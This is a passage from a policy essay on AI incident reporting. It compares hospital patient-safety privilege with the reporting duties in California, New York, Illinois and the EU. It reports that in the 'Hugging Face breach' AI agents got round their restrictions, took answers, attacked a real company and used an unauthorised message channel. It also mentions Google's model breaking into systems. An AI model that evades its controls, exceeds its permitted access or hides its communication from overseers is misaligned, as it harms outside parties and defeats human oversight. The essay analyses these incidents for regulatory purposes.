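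Developers could ask their lawyers to commission an incident report, since American law protects confidential legal advice and documents prepared for litigation, but this protection is easily lost. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security company's report on a data breach, largely because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons. A report written to teach other developers has an obvious business purpose, and a developer that shares legal advice with its rivals usually loses the protection for that advice too.

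### Privilege for hospitals that report mistakes

American hospitals had the same problem, since a frank account of a mistake could help a patient sue. In the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, Congress let them send such accounts to patient safety organisations, custodians that the federal health department lists. These organisations collect reports from several hospitals or other providers, look for patterns and send back advice. Health insurers can't run one, nor can bodies that license or regulate hospitals.

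Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose because two vials look alike. The hospital records the dose in the patient's file, as usual. Separately, it prepares an analysis for its patient safety organisation, explaining that the vials sat side by side and that staff had complained about it before. The analysis is "patient safety work product", so the patient's lawyers can't obtain it by subpoena or use it in court, and a regulator can't demand it. They can still get the patient's file and question the nurse about what happened.

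The statute therefore protects the explanation but not the underlying facts. An equivalent statute for AI incidents would protect the account a developer writes for the custodian, but courts could still obtain the developer's logs, prompts and internal messages. The table compares this statutory protection with a private contract.

| Who wants the report | Under a private contract | Under a statute like the hospitals' |
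|---|---|---|
| A victim suing the developer | Can usually obtain it | Can obtain the logs but not the analysis |
| A regulator | Can obtain it if it has power to demand documents | Can obtain the logs, and any report other laws require |
| A prosecutor | Can subpoena it | Can obtain it if a judge finds it contains important evidence of a crime, not reasonably available elsewhere |
| A journalist with a leaked copy | Can publish it, and lawyers can probably use it | Can publish it, but it generally stays out of court, and the leaker risks a fine |

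The prosecutor's row matters more for developers than for hospitals, because a break-in may be a crime, while a dosing error seldom is. But the logs would often contain the same evidence as the analysis, and the analysis would then stay protected.

Hospitals have used the protection. In 2019, the health department's inspector general reported that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This is good evidence that hospitals will join a protected scheme, but it doesn't show how many patients the scheme has saved or whether hospitals report their worst mistakes.

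The privilege may prevent an injured patient from ever seeing the clearest explanation of what went wrong, and it gives hospitals an incentive to label embarrassing documents as work product. The usual answer is that without the privilege, nobody would write the explanation down. This is plausible for near misses, which an AI developer could easily leave unrecorded, but less convincing for a serious break-in, which the developer has to investigate anyway.

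Courts have limited the protection where another law requires a report. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use the 2005 Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. If AI developers had a similar privilege, every new law requiring reports would narrow it. Lawmakers could reserve the privilege for near misses and for analysis that goes beyond what those laws require.

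### Reporting duties in three states and the EU

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Institute for Law and AI, 2026). Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is deception by the model against its developer.

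The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act requires every developer of the most capable models on the EU market to report serious incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious cybersecurity breach |
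| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News | Duties since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

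The state laws require little more than a date and a short description, which is too little for another developer to learn how to prevent the same accident. The Code requires much more detail. Signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. They send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

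Confidentiality rules protect developers but also limit what others can learn from incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, though officials may pass them to other parts of government. EU authorities must protect trade secrets, but can share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of developers' assessments of how they use their own models. They give the example of important findings that stay within an Illinois agency.

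### The Hugging Face breach as a test

No one died or suffered injury in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so OpenAI could have owed a report under the state definition only if its models had practised deception. Arnold and Llerena split that part of the definition into three elements and doubt that the breach satisfies all of them:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got round their restrictions and took the answers, but perhaps they were simply using every available means to finish the task.
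- This must happen outside a test designed to elicit it. The test was meant to measure hacking within a closed environment, and OpenAI hadn't designed it to produce an attack on a real company, so this element is arguably met.
- The incident must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest to establish, because the breach did limited damage and most advances in capability could increase the risk to some extent.

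Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI's technical report. That report described the agents' unauthorised message channel, which strengthens the case for deception a little and the case for the third element even less. A careful lawyer could still have advised OpenAI in good faith that it had no duty to report to California, the only one of the three states whose law I would expect to have mattered in July.

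The EU Code fits the breach better. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so if the duty applied, OpenAI would have had until about 25 July. OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach was serious or whether the Act covers an unreleased model. Holland & Knight says roughly 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

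OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly on 21 July, sooner than any of these deadlines required. The deadlines would have made more difference to Google, which did not disclose its break-ins for weeks, but the state definition probably would not have covered them. By Google's account, its model stopped whenever it recognised a real system, which is hard to describe as deception.

### Near misses and the limits of a legal duty

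The main argument for a legal duty to report is that no company has to report first. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A duty on every developer removes that disadvantage without thresholds, signatures or mediators. It also binds a company like Meta, which might never sign a pledge.

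However, a duty triggered by harm mostly covers events that people would hear about anyway. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. In one, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The harm was low but could have been severe if somebody had exploited the flaw, and only the rule for near misses flagged it. The paper found that SB 53 and the EU Act mostly apply only once harm is confirmed. Even the paper's own rules screened out another near miss, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin.

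They propose a short list of events that developers must always report, whether or not the events have caused harm. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. The list includes a developer's loss of control over its model, which would plausibly have covered the Hugging Face breach. They would also assess incidents with a shared cause together, as already happens under EU rules for financial companies. This would suit the break-ins in Irregular's test environments, which looked like separate accidents at separate companies.

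Broader triggers also give developers more reason not to look for problems, since they would have to report more of what they find. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies anonymise and combine some reports. They also suggest replacing some urgent deadlines with periodic reports, so that staff can deal with an incident before writing about it.

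The other weakness is that a report to the government may never reach the developers who could use it. In the earlier example with two developers, each gets 2 if both report publicly. If the law instead makes both report in confidence to an agency that passes nothing on, each loses 1 by reporting and learns nothing from the other, which leaves both worse off than if neither had reported. The example leaves out that the agency may use the reports to protect the public.

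California's law partly addresses this by requiring, starting in 2027, an annual summary of the reports in anonymized and aggregated form. A rival might wait a year for the summary and then find nothing in it about an incident's cause that it could act on.

A pledge is still useful, then, for near misses and for getting reports to rivals. Developers could attach it to the legal duty with an invented clause like this:

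> A signatory that is legally required to report an incident to a government body will, within seven days of filing the report, send the other signatories an account of the cause and the fix. The account will exclude prices, customers and release plans. This duty applies regardless of how many other developers have signed.

The clause needs no threshold because the law already requires every developer to file incident reports. A signatory would still give its rivals information that a non-signatory withheld, but it would not be admitting to an incident that the authorities didn't know about. Near misses would stay under the model clause until a legislature extended the reporting duty to them.
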